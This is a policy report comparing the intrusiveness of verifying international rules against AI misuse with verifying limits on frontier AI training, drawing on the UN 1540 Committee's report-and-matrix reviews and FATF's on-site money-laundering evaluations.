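# How Intrusive It Is to Check AI Misuse Rules Compared with Limits on Frontier AI Development

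## The two kinds of rule and how to measure intrusiveness

Governments that want to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement can make two broad kinds of promise. They can promise to stop private people and groups from using AI to cause serious harm, such as a terrorist attack with a disease that an AI system helped to design. They can also promise to limit the most powerful AI systems that they and their companies build. To check whether a state keeps either promise, other governments need to look inside it in some way, at its laws and police work or at its computers and laboratories. A check is more intrusive the further outsiders can see into a state's territory, facilities and secrets, and the less the state can refuse.

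### Rules against misuse

*Misuse rules* are international rules that require states to stop non-state actors from using AI to cause serious harm. A non-state actor is a person or group acting without a state's authority, such as a terrorist cell or a gang of online extortionists. A typical misuse rule might require every member state to criminalize planning a biological attack with an AI system, and to prosecute people who try. Since 2004, the UN Security Council has required all states to take similar steps on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its 1540 Committee tracks their progress by reading national reports and laws.

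A misuse rule requires a state to prevent certain conduct by others. A government complies by passing a statute, assigning a regulator to apply it and sending the police after offenders, all of which is ordinary government work. Most governments want to do this for their own reasons, since a terrorist with an engineered virus threatens the country he lives in at least as much as any other. The most likely breach is therefore neglect, such as never passing the law or employing no police who understand the technology. Some governments do shelter or arm violent groups that they find useful, and the rule constrains them more.

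### Limits on frontier development

*Frontier development limits* are international limits on how powerful an AI system may be or how developers may build it. They bind both states and the companies in them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable systems of the day, which a few companies build at great expense. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, works through the example of an agreement among the NATO members and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. The parties would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions.

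Limits on frontier AI development restrain the state itself. They cover its own military and research agencies, as well as companies whose success brings it tax revenue, exports and military advantage. A government can therefore have a motive to cheat, or to ignore a company's cheating, that it rarely has when the rules target terrorists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI unless they can be sure that others do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. The paper therefore looks for checks that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation, a far more demanding standard than someone checking published statutes has to meet.

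Two rules can guard against the same harm and still be of different kinds. One rule that Baker and colleagues discuss would make developers test future frontier models for how much they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before a large-scale release. Like a misuse rule, it aims to keep weapons away from terrorists. But it belongs with the frontier limits, because it binds the developer and an outsider checking it would have to learn something about the model.

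Both kinds of rule have precedents. Baker and colleagues argue that a severe enough threat can bring rivals to cooperate quickly, citing the responses to the September 11, 2001 attacks and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. After September 11, the UN Security Council ordered every state to cut off money and shelter for terrorists. After the missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union went on to negotiate limits on their own weapons.

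### Counting the computing behind a model

Most proposals for frontier limits count computing power, usually shortened to *compute*, so a few technical terms come up again and again.

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers called parameters. Developers find good values for these numbers in a *training run*, in which computers feed the model large amounts of text, images or other data, measure the error in its outputs, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat this for weeks or months. A *FLOP* (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

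Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days, or about 8.6 million seconds, on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at a precision common in training. Together the chips could perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.6 × 10^6 operations, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and if they reach 40 percent of their top speed, the run comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

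A *compute threshold* is the number of FLOP above which a training run falls under a rule. The rule may forbid larger runs, as in Finke's example, or attach duties such as testing and reporting to them. The run just described would fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but if the developer kept the same chips running for a full year, the total would reach about 1.3 × 10^26 and the rule would apply. To check whether a run crossed the threshold, an outsider therefore needs to know how many chips it used, how fast they are, how long they ran and how fully they were used.

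A FLOP count is an uncertain measure of danger. Finke notes that AI would keep improving under a cap because developers would find better data and more efficient methods. Baker and colleagues study whether outsiders could confirm the count, and they treat whether staying under a given limit achieves the policy's purpose as a separate question.

Large training runs take place in *data centers*, buildings that house thousands of computers along with the power supply and cooling they need. Baker and colleagues confine their study to uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that smaller activity need not be checked. The largest sites can each draw a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data center is 12 months, and that the fastest completed frontier facility took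 about 4 months.

Frontier AI development is large enough that inspectors checking a limit on it have sites to visit. Misuse may require only a laptop and an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A treaty body could not inspect the world's laptops, but it can examine whether each state has laws against misuse and people to enforce them.

### Being bound and being watched

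A state that accepts a rule gives something up, and scholars call this loss a *sovereignty cost*. The term is central to Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's article "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000). Their definition, as quoted in Hathaway's *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2007), ranges from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", through the loss of authority over decisions in a whole field, to "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty". Having to ban one pesticide is at the low end of this range, and handing trade policy to a regional union is much higher.

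*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes Abbott and Snidal's scheme for explaining why governments so often choose "soft" law over "hard". A rule is harder the more firmly it binds, the more precise its wording, and the more power it gives a third party to interpret and apply it. Hard rules in sensitive areas infringe on sovereignty, and governments bargain over them fiercely and at length. Softer rules infringe less and take less bargaining. This scheme partly separates the two kinds of AI rule. A cap on training compute is a number, which leaves little room for interpretation, while a misuse rule can require "effective measures" and let each government decide what those are.

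Hathaway, a legal scholar, thinks the definition is too broad. Read literally, it makes every event that changes an outcome a loss of sovereignty. Hathaway prefers to speak of lost autonomy, and concludes that an agreement which gives no authority to an international institution probably takes little or nothing from a state. That seems right for many treaties, but it leaves out too much for frontier AI. If every party obeyed a compute cap that had no inspectors, secretariat or court, they would have lost almost nothing under the narrow definition. Yet each of the leading AI powers would have given up the chance to build the systems it most wanted, and its government would surely see that as a loss. The broad definition includes this loss, and Hathaway's objection is much weaker if the definition is limited to what a state gives up by accepting a rule.

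The burden has two parts, the loss of freedom to decide (*being bound*) and the loss of privacy from outsiders (*being watched*). This division resembles the one Bradley and Kelley (2008) draw in *The Concept of International Delegation* between commitments, in which states promise to behave in certain ways, and delegations, in which states grant an international body authority to make decisions or take actions. They list eight types of authority that states may grant, and monitoring and enforcement together make up one of them. Their example is the UN convention on the rights of migrant workers. Its first 71 articles contain promises, and later articles set up a committee and let each state choose how much of the committee's authority to accept.

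A state can therefore be bound by an agreement with little monitoring. An extradition treaty, as Hathaway points out, binds both parties but gives nobody any authority. A state can also be watched without having promised anything, since foreign intelligence services collect what they can. A right to leave the agreement makes being bound less burdensome but doesn't reduce monitoring. Finke expects governments to insist on such a right for AI, because their view of its risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields, and recommends a notice period of four months. Only about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey set a shorter one.

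For both parts, Hathaway adds that a state that freely agrees to a rule is exercising its sovereignty as well as giving some of it up, and may get something in return that it could not have achieved alone. A government may therefore accept a rule with a high sovereignty cost.

### Six questions

People use "intrusive" for anything from an annoying questionnaire to soldiers at the gate, so this report uses six questions to make the term more exact. The questions were made for this comparison, not taken from a treaty or textbook, and the same six are applied to every later case.

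Intrusiveness depends partly on who does the checking. A state may report to a committee of diplomats from other governments, to the permanent staff of an international organization, or to a rival's inspectors. Most governments would rather show a secret to a neutral technician than to a competitor.

One measure of intrusiveness is what inspectors see. In the least intrusive checks, they see only an account that the state wrote itself. As checks become more intrusive, they also see original records, then buildings and equipment, and, for AI, the code, the training data and the model.

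Intrusiveness depends partly on where the checking happens. A document can be read in New York without anyone crossing a border. A visit takes place on the inspected state's territory, perhaps inside a private company's premises. An instrument can stay in a building after the people who installed it have left.

*With whose consent?* A state may be free to decline each request, or it may have agreed in advance to a whole class of visits. Formal consent can mean less than it appears to, because a state that refuses may look guilty. Baker and colleagues observe that the parties to an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

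*How often?* The range runs from a single report to a sensor that never switches off.

A bad finding may lead to nothing, an offer of help, a public rebuke, or sanctions. Finke describes more extreme proposals in which the parties would collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt a violator's work by withholding their keys. Baker and colleagues urge caution about tools that both check and enforce compliance, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

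Income tax illustrates the questions because most adults know of both a mild and a severe form of checking, though the details vary by country.

| Question | Filing a tax return | A tax inspector's visit to a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | A clerk or a computer at the tax office | A trained official, in person |
| What do they see? | The figures the taxpayer entered | Receipts, bank records, the till and the stockroom |
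| Where? | At the tax office | On the taxpayer's premises |
| With whose consent? | The law demands a return, but the taxpayer fills it in | The taxpayer may have no right to refuse |
| How often? | Every year | Rarely; many shops never see one |
| What follows a bad finding? | Usually a letter and a corrected bill | A larger bill, a penalty, sometimes prosecution |

The visit is clearly more intrusive than the return, but not on every row, because the return is due every year and the inspector may never come. A single score would hide this, so the answers stay separate. The shopkeeper also worries that an inspector who comes to count the takings may notice who the suppliers are and what they charge. Governments likewise worry about what inspectors may notice in a data center.

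The two checks also depend on each other. People fill in their tax returns more or less honestly partly because the tax office can send an inspector or compare their figures with those from a bank or employer. If it could not follow up, returns would be just as easy to file, but the tax office would learn much less from them.

### The thesis to test

The thesis is that checking misuse rules is less intrusive than checking limits on frontier development. Much of the evidence that a state has carried out a misuse rule is already public, in its criminal code and regulations, while the evidence that it has kept to a compute cap lies in data centers and company files, which are among the things governments and firms guard most closely. Baker and colleagues divide the work of checking large-scale AI into two tasks. Outsiders have to confirm that a state's declared uses comply with the rules and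 that it has no undeclared ones, which includes ruling out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. The search for undeclared activity takes outsiders beyond what the state chose to show them, and the more they see, the more they may learn that a rival could use. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have modeled this trade-off for arms control.

It is fair to compare the intrusiveness of two checks only if they provide similar confidence. Reading a statute shows that a law exists but not whether the police enforce it, so a body that wanted to know about enforcement would have to ask for more than the text. For limits on AI development, Baker and colleagues describe devices that might confirm facts about a training run while keeping the model, data and code confidential, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. The difference in intrusiveness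 therefore depends on how much assurance governments demand from each kind of rule, as well as on the subject of the rule.

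## The 1540 Committee, which reads reports and laws

The United Nations has been checking compliance with one misuse rule for more than twenty years. Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted on 28 April 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. All fifteen members of the Council sit on the 1540 Committee.

### What every state has to do

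Under the resolution, a state must not give any support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons or the means of delivering them. It must also pass and enforce laws that forbid such conduct, including by accomplices and financiers. It must account for and guard dangerous materials, police its borders against smuggling, and control exports. A country with no nuclear plant and hardly any chemical industry has the same obligations, since a smuggler might use its ports or banks.

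The duties are broad and loosely worded. Laws and controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", but governments disagree about what is appropriate. Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, an early legal analysis, notes that the resolution covers materials listed in "relevant" treaties and arrangements without naming any of them. The resolution also does not specify which control list customs services should use. Ahlström thought the definitions might raise more questions than they answered. The term "non-state actor" is clearer. It applies regardless of motive, so it covers a smuggler working for money as well as a terrorist.

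### Why the Council legislated, and India's objection

In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo with nerve agent, but governments paid little attention to non-state actors seeking such weapons until September 11, 2001. Then in February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that sold nuclear technology to other countries. The existing treaties were poorly suited to either danger because their drafters had mostly wanted to stop weapons spreading from state to state. Only the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had detailed requirements for its parties to pass criminal laws against private offenders. Amending the nuclear and biological treaties would have taken years of negotiation. The informal groups of exporting countries could change their guidelines quickly, but they had few members.

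In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Security Council to act instead. A resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, can bind every UN member at once, including those that have signed none of the treaties. The United States first negotiated the text with the Council's other four permanent members (China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom), and the whole process took seven months.

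The shortcut annoyed many of the governments it would bind. Until recently, the Council had used Chapter VII against specific threats in specific places. Its 2001 order on terrorist financing had already departed from that practice, and now it proposed permanent weapons rules for every country. Sánchez Kiesslich (2023), in *1540 Committee*, a Mexican diplomat's account of chairing the Committee, points out that the other 176 UN members had no say in the negotiation but had to carry out the result. Ahlström reports that at an open meeting six days before the vote, most delegations that spoke supported the aim but had reservations about the procedure. India objected most sharply, in a statement quoted in the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, to the Council assuming "new and wider powers of legislation on behalf of the international community". It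 also asked "who will monitor the monitors?", since the Council would both write the rules and oversee them.

The Council has the better case on the legal part of this question. Article 39 of the Charter lets the Council identify a "threat to the peace" but doesn't define the term, and it doesn't require the threat to arise from one specific situation. The measures listed in Article 41 are only examples of what the Council may do. Ahlström concludes from this that the resolution does not plainly exceed the Council's powers. The best counterargument, which Ahlström also records, is that the Charter lets the Council only make recommendations on armaments in general. It's less clear that this limit protects private arms networks than that it protects the arsenals of states.

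The other part concerns legitimacy, which no reading of Article 41 can settle. Ahlström suggests judging it by whether states carry out the resolution. India objected to the procedure but did not refuse to comply. In 2021 it wanted to chair the Committee, but the permanent members could not agree to that, probably because India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 2026 India and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) trained officials from nine countries to carry out the resolution.

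The resentment affected how the Council set up the checking. During the negotiations, the sponsors added language about states cooperating through regional and international organizations. The Council also *decided* that states shall pass laws and keep controls, which makes those duties binding, but it only *called upon* them to report what they had done. The resolution included no sanctions for failure. In Abbott and Snidal's terms for hard and soft law, it is very binding but rather vague, and it gives outsiders almost no power to interpret or enforce it.

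### From a national report to a published matrix

The check begins with a national report, in which a government describes the measures it has taken or intends to take. The Committee's specialist staff, the Group of Experts, break the resolution down into a long table called the 1540 matrix, with one field for each element of each duty. For example, the duty to account for dangerous material becomes separate fields for its production, use, storage and transport. The experts use the national report to fill in the table for that country, citing the laws they find. According to the Committee's public guide, *1540 Matrices*, they may add other official government information, including what the state has told international organizations.

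The Committee then sends the draft to the state concerned and asks for comments and any missing information. On 31 August 2005, for example, it wrote to Uruguay, and the *Letter dated 7 November 2005 from the Permanent Representative of Uruguay* (2005) gave the government's reply, which welcomed a "transparent and cooperative dialogue" with the Committee. Once the state and the Committee agree on the contents, the Committee approves the matrix and, if the state consents, puts it on its website. The Committee must decide everything unanimously, so any of its fifteen members can also hold up a matrix.

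A field can hold one of four entries.

| Entry | What it means |
|---|---|
| X | The Committee considers that the state has taken the required steps, or has cited a specific law or official action as evidence of them |
| ? | The laws or measures cited may not be relevant, or the references are incomplete |
| NA | The state has declared in a legally binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities |
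| Blank | The Committee has too little information to enter an X or a ? |

None of the entries in the Committee's matrices means that a state has broken the rule. The closest is a blank, which can mean either that the state has no such law or that it has one and never reported it. The Committee warns that an X may not mean the state has fully met the obligation, and its guide describes the matrices as "not a tool for measuring compliance by States". The Committee uses them to talk with governments and to work out who needs help.

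Kenya's export controls show how a row gets filled. One row in the export section is for recording whether the country has a control list, a list of the materials, equipment and technology that nobody may export without permission. Clause 4 of *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026*, which Kenya's National Assembly published on 24 March 2026, provides for a National Control List, and clause 5 sets up a committee to run the system.

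Suppose an expert has to update this row with the bill as the only evidence. A bill is a proposal, so it supplies no legal basis and can't earn an X. If the expert also finds an older Kenyan customs law that touches on some of these goods, the right entry is a question mark, because the reference is incomplete. If the expert finds nothing else, the field stays blank. On the day the bill becomes law and Kenya cites clause 4, the entry can change to an X. It could remain an X for years whether or not Kenya ever hires an officer who can tell a centrifuge part from a pump. (Kenya's real matrix may draw on other measures. The example applies the Committee's rules to this one bill.)

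Kenya does not seem to be resisting the resolution. It sat on the Council in 2021 and 2022 and, according to Sánchez Kiesslich, pushed to finish the Committee's big review. Its officials attended the Indian course a few weeks before the bill appeared. Yet Kenya was still working on this law almost 22 years after the Council had ordered every state to control exports. This fits the earlier point that states are most likely to breach a misuse rule through neglect.

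### The record in numbers

According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), given on 19 November 2025, 185 states had reported at least once and eight had never reported. The Committee had written to those eight in September, offering help. By March 2026, 157 states had named a national point of contact, an official who answers for the resolution at home, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work. But naming a contact may not achieve much. In a 2020 survey that the Stimson Center describes, researchers reached 105 of the 123 contacts then listed and received 34 replies, and many contacts had difficulty with reporting or were unclear about their role.

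Although 96 percent of states had reported by late 2025, the matrices show much less progress. Every few years the Committee carries out a comprehensive review of how far states have implemented the resolution. The latest, finished on 29 November 2022, put implementation at 56 percent worldwide, up by about 6 percent since the 2016 review. According to a Stimson Center (2024) commentary for the resolution's twentieth anniversary, the reviewers calculated this figure by dividing the number of filled fields in all the matrices by the total number of fields, which means that more than two fifths of the fields were empty.

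This percentage counts a law that nobody applies the same as a law that the police enforce daily. It can also rise without any government changing anything, because a state may tell the Committee about a statute it has had for decades. The Committee also shortened the template in 2017, between the two reviews, which makes them harder to compare.

The next review, due by December 2027, will produce the next worldwide percentage. The Committee agreed on a procedure for it in December 2025 and has begun updating every state's matrix. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter for officials who work on the resolution, reports that the Committee asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026.

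The Committee is doing this work short of staff and leadership. In March 2026 only six of its nine expert posts were filled. It also began the year without a chair. Council members settle the chairs of all their committees as one package, and Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over the committee on Iran sanctions. China and Russia maintain that those sanctions have lapsed and the Iran committee no longer exists, while France, the United Kingdom and the United States insist on giving it a chair. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reported that the dispute was still unresolved in August.

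Whichever country holds the Council's monthly presidency has meanwhile handled the urgent business. Some members apparently want it to handle nothing more, since there would be less pressure to compromise if a committee could run normally without a chair. There was a similar delay in 2025, when members agreed on chairs only at the end of May. As a result, the 1540 Committee went more than six months without a formal meeting. Its own list of meetings puts the 105th on 2 December 2024 and the 106th on 17 June 2025.

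### Visits by invitation and the quarrel over the experts

The Committee also does some work in person. In the year or so before November 2025, the Committee and its experts visited four states, at their invitation, to help with voluntary action plans, in which a government sets out what it still intends to do. By then, 39 states had submitted 48 such plans or updates. This work resembles a workshop. When Costa Rica worked on its plan in April 2026, UNODA organized a two-day event in San José with the Committee and a regional counter-terrorism body. More than 40 people from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions took part, and Germany paid for it.

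A few states have gone further and examined one another. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan held a three-way peer review in Dushanbe in 2017. The *Philippines Singapore Peer Review 2024* (2024) records a later one, which Japan and UNODA supported, and the two governments had the outcome document passed on to the Committee. Officials who run one country's controls question officials who run another's, so they can probably learn things that someone reading reports in New York would not. But these reviews are uncommon and take place only when the states ask for them, which a country with something to hide won't do.

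The experts have less freedom than the staff of comparable UN bodies. The Stimson Center notes that they have no agreed mandate to contact a government unprompted, and they may not advise a state directly on which parts of the resolution to tackle first. Their proposals go to all fifteen Committee members, any one of whom can block them by objecting.

The United States wants to loosen these rules. At the consultations for the 2022 review, it complained that the experts had to seek "individual approval for each and every action" and said that no other Council body worked under such constraints. Russia wants the Committee to keep strict direction of the experts. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) recounts that early in 2022 Russia warned against turning the Committee into "an invigilator, controller or judge" and against letting experts interfere in states' internal affairs.

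The two sides clashed that November, when the Committee's mandate was about to expire. Mexico, as chair, proposed an annex to the new resolution that would spell out what the experts could do. Several members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Ireland, supported it. China, India and Russia preferred to settle the question inside the Committee, and Russia blocked the draft. Mexico dropped the annex, and on 30 November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2663, which extended the Committee's mandate by ten years and required it to review its internal guidelines on the experts by April 2023.

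In November 2025 the United States still complained that the committee's experts could not attend regional meetings because one Security Council member objected, and Russia still opposed what it saw as attempts to expand the experts' role.

Russia's position serves its own interests, but the worry behind it has some merit. Many governments agreed to let others legislate for them on the understanding that nobody would judge them. If experts could choose which countries to question, their choices would send a political message even if the experts didn't intend one. But under Russia's position, the people who know most about the gaps in the world's controls can't raise them with a government unless somebody asks.

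### What reading can find and what it can't

The experts can learn from reports and statutes that a country has never made it a crime to possess a biological weapon, has a law with no penalty, or controls exports but not goods passing through its ports. They can also compare a national report with what the same government has told other organizations and ask about any mismatch. The Committee publishes the matrices, so others can use them too. In *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, Gibson and Shirazyan used the reports and matrices to find out which states apply their weapons laws to conduct abroad.

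Khan's network shows the limits of reviewing reports and laws. It depended on manufacturers, shippers and brokers who sold sensitive goods across borders. If the matrix had existed in the 1990s and every country involved had had a full set of export laws, every row would have held an X while the trade continued. To discover the trade, somebody would have had to open crates, question customs officers or follow payments, and the Committee does none of this. Nor could it easily detect a government that breaks the resolution's first duty by secretly arming a group, because that government writes its own report.

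The matrix has columns for enforcement, but a state can enter mainly the penalties and agencies its laws provide for, not how often anyone has used them. The Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates countries' controls on money laundering, sends assessors to find that out.

The resolution has probably changed some laws, though nobody can say how many. More fields are filled than in 2016, and UNODA's newsletter reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations now have export-control laws, after considerable progress over the past decade. But those countries had other reasons to pass them. Trading partners want assurance that sensitive goods won't be diverted, and the chemical weapons treaty calls for some of the same legislation. To isolate the resolution's effect, a researcher would need to compare states that received the Committee's attention with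 similar states that did not, but the Council addressed the resolution to every state on the same day.

There is even less evidence that it has stopped weapons from spreading. Terrorists had rarely used such weapons before 2004, so their rare use since then proves little. North Korea has kept expanding its nuclear and missile programs. The Stimson Center's anniversary commentary cites an analysis of how it does so with help from lawyers, accountants and other professionals whom many countries leave unregulated. Resolution 1540 can't stop a state's own weapons program, but it was meant to reach private people like these helpers.

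Defenders of the method reply that the Committee relies on cooperation and never set out to catch violators, and that a government that fears no punishment has less reason to hide its gaps, including from those who might help fill them. They also argue that writing the report is useful in itself. The Stimson Center observes that it makes the ministries of trade, finance, health and foreign affairs find out what the others are doing. Defenders can also point to governments' acceptance of the resolution. Sánchez Kiesslich found less opposition to its universal reach at the 2022 consultations than before, and the Council renewed the Committee's mandate unanimously nine months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

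The point about acceptance is the strongest of these, and it answers Ahlström's test fairly well. The point about candor would be more persuasive if candid states reliably received help. States made only five requests for assistance in the year to October 2025, although 46 states and 20 organizations had offered it. The 2024 commentary describes the Committee's system for matching requests with offers as hard for needy states to use. Several poorer governments said at the 2022 consultations that they were committed to the resolution but had more urgent economic needs than a legal code for weapons they don't possess. Their main obstacle is a lack of money and staff, and closer inspection would add to their burden without providing either.

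No one claims in these replies that the Committee knows whether states enforce their laws. The check is therefore light partly because the Committee tries to find out so little. Members who wanted it to do more have so far failed to get the fifteen votes they need. The same negotiations in 2022 also stalled over how even to refer to new technologies, which matters for proposals to extend the resolution to AI.

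### The six questions answered

Resolution 1540 imposes heavy obligations on states but involves little monitoring. Any government would have trouble denying that it must have these laws, yet it can complete a whole review cycle without meeting an outsider. The answers below cover the routine reading of reports separately from visits because the two differ on nearly every question.

| Question | The matrix | A visit by invitation |
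|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | Up to nine UN experts, then diplomats from the Council's fifteen members, some of them possibly rivals | The Committee and its experts, often with a regional organization |
| What do they see? | The state's own account, its published laws and other official information | What the host chooses to present, mostly plans and officials rather than sites |
| Where? | In New York | In the host country, usually in meeting rooms |
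| With whose consent? | The state decides whether to report, comments on the draft and can refuse publication | Only the host can start it |
| How often? | One initial report, updates when the state wishes, and a worldwide review about every five years | Four states in roughly a year |
| What follows a bad finding? | A blank field, perhaps a letter offering help | Advice, or a draft action plan |

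## Money-laundering evaluations, which send assessors

International rules against money laundering tell states to police private people and firms, as the rules overseen by the 1540 Committee do, but they are checked more intrusively. A country that accepts them receives a team of foreign officials for two or three weeks. The team questions its police, prosecutors and bankers, and the ratings that follow are public. So the subject of the 1540 rules doesn't by itself explain why governments check them lightly.

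### Forty recommendations and two sets of ratings

A group of rich countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, in 1989 to fight money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income. It later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. On proliferation, it is concerned only with whether people can evade the financial sanctions that the UN has imposed over weapons programs.

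FATF's 40 Recommendations call on governments to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing and to freeze the assets of people under UN sanctions. Governments must also require banks to identify their customers, keep records, and report suspicious payments to a national office called a financial intelligence unit. Similar duties apply to lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and others whose services launderers use. The Recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, either as FATF members or through nine regional bodies that evaluate their own members.

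Like resolution 1540, the Recommendations work through states because the offenders are private, and only a state can license a bank, demand its records or arrest its customers. They also add a layer of oversight, since the state orders private firms to watch their customers and then has to supervise the firms. FATF rates each country separately on *technical compliance* and *effectiveness*. For technical compliance, assessors check whether the required laws and institutions exist, and rate the country on each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they judge whether the system gets results, and rate it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "Immediate Outcomes", such as how well the country supervises its non-financial businesses.

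### From questionnaire to plenary

FATF calls the whole process a *mutual evaluation* because members examine one another. Under FATF's (2022) procedures for its current round, preparation starts at least 18 months before the final discussion.

Seven months before the visit, the country answers a questionnaire about changes in its laws and explains where it thinks its main risks lie. FATF also invites other governments to describe, with good and bad examples, how well the country has cooperated with them. The country can read these comments and respond. The assessors therefore start with evidence from outside the country, which the 1540 experts seldom have.

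The team usually has five or six assessors, most of them officials from other member governments, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. They review the laws at their desks and send the country two drafts, the second with provisional ratings, about three months before the visit. They count only measures in force by the end of the visit, so a bill like Kenya's would earn no credit here either. FATF also assesses what the laws in force have achieved, and about four months before the visit the country sends cases and statistics for each of the 11 outcomes. The country must show that its system works, or its ratings suffer.

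The visit normally lasts 13 to 16 working days, nine or ten of them filled with meetings. The assessors can ask to meet any relevant agency, which is supposed to send operational staff as well as its official representatives. They also meet banks and other private firms, without a government official in the room if they think one would inhibit the discussion, so that a bank's compliance officer can tell them, for example, that the regulator hasn't visited in years.

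Assessors have limited access. They have no power to search an office or take a file, the country may redact the documents it hands over, and most meetings happen in one place to save travel. Everyone with access to confidential papers signs an agreement not to disclose them. The host country must also take precautions against listening devices while the assessors deliberate.

At least 27 weeks pass between the visit and the plenary, the meeting of all members that adopts the report. During that time, the country comments on two drafts and meets the assessors face to face, and reviewers from other countries and organizations check the draft for consistency with earlier reports. The plenary then spends three or four hours on a short list of disputed points. It changes the text only by consensus, so a country that dislikes a rating has to persuade the other members to change it. In the 1540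 Committee, by contrast, a single member that objects can delay a matrix.

The report comes with a "roadmap" of the most important reforms, which FATF expects the country to fully or largely complete within three years. A country with good ratings reports on its own progress. A country with a low rating on even one outcome goes into *enhanced follow-up*, in which experts from other members judge its progress. The countries with the worst results enter a review that can lead to public listing.

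### The United States in 2026

The latest evaluation of the United States is an example of this process applied to a large and powerful state. FATF carried it out jointly with the regional bodies for Asia and the Pacific and for the Caribbean (FATF 2026). The assessors visited the country from 9 to 27 March 2026, the plenary adopted their report in October, and FATF published it on 1 December.

*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece by a writer on offshore finance, reports that the United States was rated compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. Its effectiveness was rated high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and low on the other two. One low rating was for supervising businesses outside finance, because lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive duties against money laundering.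 The other was for knowing who owns companies.

The *beneficial owner* of a company is the real person who owns or controls it, whatever name is on the paperwork. Criminals like companies whose beneficial owner nobody can discover. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) found serious gaps in American law on beneficial ownership. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and reporting began in January 2024. In response, FATF's members raised the American rating on the relevant Recommendation from non-compliant to largely compliant, according to FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

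In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from the rule. The assessors who arrived a year later compared the 32 million companies the rule was originally meant to cover with the roughly 11,667 foreign companies a year it still covered. They rated the United States partially compliant on that Recommendation and gave it the same low effectiveness rating as in 2016. Someone reading the regulations in New York could have found the exemption, but the assessors also reported on its practical effect. They found that investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but that scattered information and slow access keep them from doing so systematically.

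In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announced that the exemption was permanent and that the bureau would delete what Americans had already reported. FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies. Two months later, FATF adopted a roadmap asking the United States to remove the exemption for American owners. The headline of the Treasury's press release on the evaluation said that FATF recognized the American system as effective, while the trade journalist Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, reported that the evaluation found the country falling short. The ratings give some support to both accounts.

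### What listing costs, and whether it changes laws

A country enters FATF's listing review if it has, for example, 15 or more poor technical ratings, or low effectiveness on at least six outcomes. It normally gets a year to improve. If it hasn't done enough by then, its government commits to a revised roadmap and FATF publicly names it as a jurisdiction under increased monitoring, known as the gray list. If the government refuses or stalls, FATF can ask members to have their banks take extra care with the country, and after that to apply countermeasures. To leave the gray list, a country has to complete the roadmap and host another visit, normally lasting two days, during which reviewers also meet a minister.

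The gray list changes often. The U.S. Treasury (2026) reported that FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina in June and removed Namibia and Algeria. In October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the more serious "call for action" list, often called the black list.

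FATF can't fine anyone, but when it lists countries, banks and investors ask more questions, charge more or leave. After the October changes, FinCEN told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on these countries when reviewing their own policies.

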